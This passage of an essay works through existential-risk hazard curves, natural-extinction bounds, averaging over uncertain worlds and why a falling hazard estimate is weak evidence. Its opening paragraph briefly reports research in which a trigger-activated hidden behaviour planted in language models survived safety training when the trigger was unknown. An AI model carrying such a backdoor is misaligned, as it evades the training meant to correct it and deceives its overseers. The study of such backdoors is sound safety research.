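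The method matters as much as the amount of effort. When classifiers were trained against a weaker attack, the stronger attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time, regardless of classifier size or training length. In a second experiment, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in language models that appeared only after a trigger phrase. Training removed it within 128 to 256 examples when the trainers knew the trigger, but it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes when they did not.

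## Survival over finite horizons and with unknown exponents

Nobody is likely to measure the exponents behind a civilization's hazard even as precisely as Canale measured the exponent for text classifiers. But differences much smaller than Canale's margin of error can determine whether the cumulative hazard is finite.

### Five hazard curves

Suppose that the hazard is 0.1% a year today and then follows

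δ(t) = 0.001·(1 + t/100)^(−κ),

where t is the number of years from now. Integrating this gives the following chances of survival.

| κ | 1,000 years | 1 million years | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 1.1 | 80.8% | 54.8% | 36.8% |
| 1.01 | 78.9% | 41.5% | 0.0045% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 39.8% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 76.3% | 22.0% | 0 |

All five curves give a 93% to 95% chance of surviving the first century. The cumulative hazard is finite at κ = 1.01 and infinite at κ = 1, but the chances of survival differ by only 0.2 percentage points after a thousand years and by less than two points after a million. The chance at κ = 1.01 becomes twice the chance at κ = 1 (3.8% compared with 1.9%) only after about 17 billion billion years, more than a billion times the age of the universe.

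No observer could tell these two curves apart in time to act on the difference. After a thousand years, the hazards are 0.0089% and 0.0091% a year. Under power-law decay with a safety exponent β of 0.3 and a constant danger, the curves correspond to safety budgets growing roughly as t^3.37 and t^3.33. Both budgets grow about 3,000-fold in the first thousand years, and by then they differ by 8%.

Over any period people can plan for, lowering the hazard today matters far more than raising κ slightly above 1. A society that halved its initial hazard to 0.05% a year but kept κ = 1 would have a 63% chance of surviving a million years, compared with 41.5% for one that started at 0.1% with κ = 1.01. The first society would remain more likely to have survived for about 10^71 years, even though its long-run survival probability is zero.

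Expected lifespan can be infinite even when catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. At κ = 1, the chance of surviving t years is (1 + t/100)^(−0.1). Half of all civilizations with these odds would be gone after 102,300 years, but the rest would last so long that the average lifespan is infinite. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often last even longer, warns against relying on such averages. They depend entirely on durations far beyond any data, which a danger missing from the model could cut short. Medians are less sensitive to this problem.

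### Natural extinction

The curves omit the risk of natural extinction, for example from an asteroid or a supervolcano. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use how long humanity has already survived to estimate how high this risk could be.

*Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a constant hazard of one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. At one in 87,000 a year, it would be one in ten. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and it would have a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long at a constant hazard of one in 870,000 a year.

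This last figure is the bound that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, and it is the least secure of the three. An outcome with a one-in-ten chance is not very surprising. A genus also survives as long as any one of its species does, so its record may be longer than a single species would typically last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves list estimates for mammals as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 a year, which is above the bound.

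A long record might also reflect survivorship bias, because a species that died out early would have nobody to study its fossils. To test this, they model the appearance of scientific observers as a chance event. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year and observers take a million years to appear on average. Most lineages die out first, and the few that produce observers do so after about 1,000 years, so those observers find a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high hazard, and in this model the bias never raises the bounds by more than a factor of two. The bias is severe only if observers almost never appear early, which they consider implausible.

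A natural hazard of one in 870,000 a year would hardly affect the thousand-year column of the table. It would multiply every chance of survival by 0.32 over a million years and by about 1/98,000 over ten million years. The self-inflicted hazard falls below the natural one after about 2,900 years if κ is 2 and after 87,000 years if κ is 1.

It is then more useful to ask whether natural extinction comes before any self-inflicted catastrophe than whether civilization survives forever. With the natural hazard at one in 870,000, the chance that natural extinction comes first is 90% for κ = 2, 57% for 1.1, 45% for 1.01, 43% for 1 and 27% for 0.9. If the natural hazard were ten times lower, the chances for 1.01 and 1 would be 36% and 34%. In both cases, the chance is only about two percentage points higher for κ = 1.01, where the cumulative hazard is finite, than for κ = 1, where it is infinite.

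Humanity's long survival is little evidence about dangers that earlier humans did not face. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most conservative bound for natural extinction.

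Applying their method to the 77 years since 1949 gives a much weaker bound. Even if the man-made hazard is 3% a year, there is a one-in-ten chance of going that long without a catastrophe. If the hazard varies, the method limits only its average over the period, so it cannot show whether the hazard was rising or falling.

### Averaging across possible worlds

Since nobody knows which law or exponents apply, long-run survival is an average over the possibilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that world i is the real one, and Xᵢ the cumulative hazard in that world. The overall probability of long-run survival is

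p₁·exp(−X₁) + p₂·exp(−X₂) + …

The probability of surviving forever, averaged over possible worlds, is positive if at least one world with positive probability has a finite cumulative hazard X. For example, if X has a 20% chance of being 0.25 and an 80% chance of being infinite, the survival probability is 0.2 × exp(−0.25), or about 16%. Averaging X first would wrongly give zero, because the average is infinite and exp(−∞) = 0.

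We add hazards when civilization faces several dangers at once, but we average survival probabilities when we don't know which danger is real. Suppose one danger has a cumulative hazard of 0.25 and another has an infinite one. If civilization faces both, long-run survival is impossible. If it faces only one, and each is equally likely to be the real one, its chance of long-run survival is 39%, the average of 78% and zero.

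When there are several dangers, long-run survival is more likely if they tend to be controllable together. Suppose that AI and engineered pathogens each have a 20% chance of being controllable, with a cumulative hazard of 0.25 if so and an infinite one if not. If they are independent, the chance that both are controllable is only 4%, and the probability of long-run survival is 2.4%. If both depend on the same thing, such as whether governments can cooperate, the probability of survival is 12%.

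Averaging also makes the exact position of the boundary less important. In the growth-rate condition, suppose consumption grows at 1.5% a year and safety spending at 3%, with a danger exponent ε of 0.4 and a hazard of 0.1% today. The cumulative hazard is then finite only if β is above 0.2. If β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero at the average value, 0.2, but the average chance over the whole range is 31%. Nearly all of that comes from values of β well above the boundary, since the chance of survival is still only 4% at β = 0.21. Averaging has the same effect for the exponent κ in the table. If κ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of surviving a million years is 38% and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 29%.

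These averages make a positive probability of long-run survival very easy to obtain, so the important question is how likely the favourable worlds are. Anyone who gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a world with a finite cumulative hazard must accept a positive probability of long-run survival, but that probability can be no higher than one in a billion.

A commenter on *the discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the world will end up in some stable state with probability above 50%, perhaps one where AI police systems enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If such a state lasted a billion years, even a 50% chance of reaching it would give civilization a life expectancy of at least 500 million years. However, the 50% is a personal judgment, and a stable state does not guarantee a finite cumulative hazard, because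 a small constant hazard could persist within it.

The average can still be zero if every possible world has an infinite cumulative hazard, even when some of those worlds are extremely safe. Jones's simulations, for example, draw the removable fraction of AI risk uniformly between 0 and 1. If the risk returned every decade and society had an unlimited safety budget, the remaining hazard would be a constant between zero and about 0.1% a year, with every value equally likely.

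Ord derives the average survival curve for this kind of uncertainty. If the constant hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and K, the chance of surviving t years is

(1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt),

which for large t is close to 1/(Kt). With K at 0.1% a year, this gives 63% after 1,000 years, 10% after 10,000 and 0.1% after a million. At the average hazard of 0.05%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be only 0.7%. Uncertainty makes the decline much slower than exponential, but the limit is still zero.

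### Why a falling estimate proves little

If half of 1,000 civilizations face a constant hazard of 0.2% a year and the other half face a constant 0.02%, the average hazard is 0.11%. After 2,000 years, about 9 of the higher-risk civilizations and 335 of the lower-risk ones are left, and the average hazard among the survivors is 0.025%. The average has fallen by more than three quarters, although no civilization has become safer.

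A single civilization that doesn't know its own hazard is in a similar position. Each year it survives is evidence against higher hazard rates, so its estimate of the hazard falls even if the true hazard stays the same. Ord describes this as an evidential rather than a causal increase in robustness.

Suppose that the true hazard λ is constant and that beliefs about it start as a gamma distribution, like the failure rates of the software flaws, with a density proportional to λ^(k−1)·exp(−θλ) and a mean of k/θ. After t years of survival, Bayes's rule multiplies this density by exp(−λt), which replaces θ with θ + t. The estimated hazard is then k/(θ + t). As Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show, the chance of surviving t years, averaged over the original beliefs, is

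(1 + t/θ)^(−k).

The estimate falls towards zero among survivors, but the long-run survival probability is zero as well.

With k = 0.1 and θ = 100 years, the estimate is 0.1/(100 + t) = 0.001/(1 + t/100), which is the κ = 1 curve from the table. The estimated hazard halves after a century without a catastrophe and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 900 years, while the true hazard stays constant.

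Today's estimated hazard does not determine how quickly the estimate will fall. With k = 1 and θ = 1,000 years, the estimate also starts at 0.1% a year but takes a thousand years to halve. The chance of surviving those thousand years is 50%, compared with 79% in the previous example. Setting k = 1 makes the prior exponential. Sozou found in 1998 that average survival under such a prior is 1/(1 + ct), where c is the prior's average hazard. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies his result to how AI agents value future rewards.

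The same effect occurs with discount rates, which reduce the value of future benefits much as a hazard reduces the chance of receiving them. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001) used a survey of 2,160 economists to show that even if each believes in a constant rate, their disagreement makes the effective rate fall over time. This happens because the discount factors for high rates soon approach zero and contribute little to the average, so the lower rates increasingly determine it.

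The estimated hazard also depends on when the count of safe years begins. Laplace assumed that every yearly probability of failure between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, which makes the estimate 1/(n + 2) after n safe years. Counting from 1949 gives a hazard of about 1.3% a year, while counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens* gives one in 200,000. The record since 1949 is too short to narrow down the risk of nuclear war much, and the longer record is irrelevant to it.

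*The estimated hazard can fall even while the true hazard is rising.* Ord considers a hazard that grows as a power of time, t^b, multiplied by an unknown constant that is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The estimated hazard among survivors eventually falls as (b + 1)/t. For example, if the true hazard grows in proportion to time, the estimate eventually falls as 2/t.

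This stops working when the hazard grows exponentially, because the estimate then levels off at the hazard's growth rate. In Aschenbrenner's economy with a fixed safety share, the hazard grows by 0.28% a year, so survivors with this kind of uncertainty would eventually estimate it at 0.28% a year, and surviving longer would not lower the estimate. If the hazard is constant and certain to exceed some minimum, the estimate levels off at that minimum.

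A falling hazard estimate could easily make safety spending look effective. Suppose spending grows as the square of time but does nothing, and the true hazard is constant. If the estimate falls as 1/t, plotting it against spending gives a power law with β = 0.5. The lower estimate would still be the right forecast given the original beliefs, but it would be a mistake to credit the spending or to expect more of it to lower the hazard further.

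The estimated hazard can fall fast enough to have a finite total without civilization becoming any safer. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a constant hazard of 0.1% a year and a 20% chance of no hazard at all. The estimate starts at 0.08%, falls to 0.06% after 1,000 years and to 0.003% after 5,000, and keeps falling exponentially. Its total over all time is 1.6, which corresponds to the 20% chance of long-run survival. That chance was 20% from the start, and the estimate fell only because each year of survival was further evidence that there was no hazard.

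Ord points out that inspecting individual objects, or experimenting repeatedly on one, would show whether the objects are improving or the weaker ones are gradually being lost. A civilization cannot repeat its own history, but it can test particular safeguards and count near misses. If safeguards fail less often under the same tests, that is evidence of a falling hazard that another century of survival would not provide.
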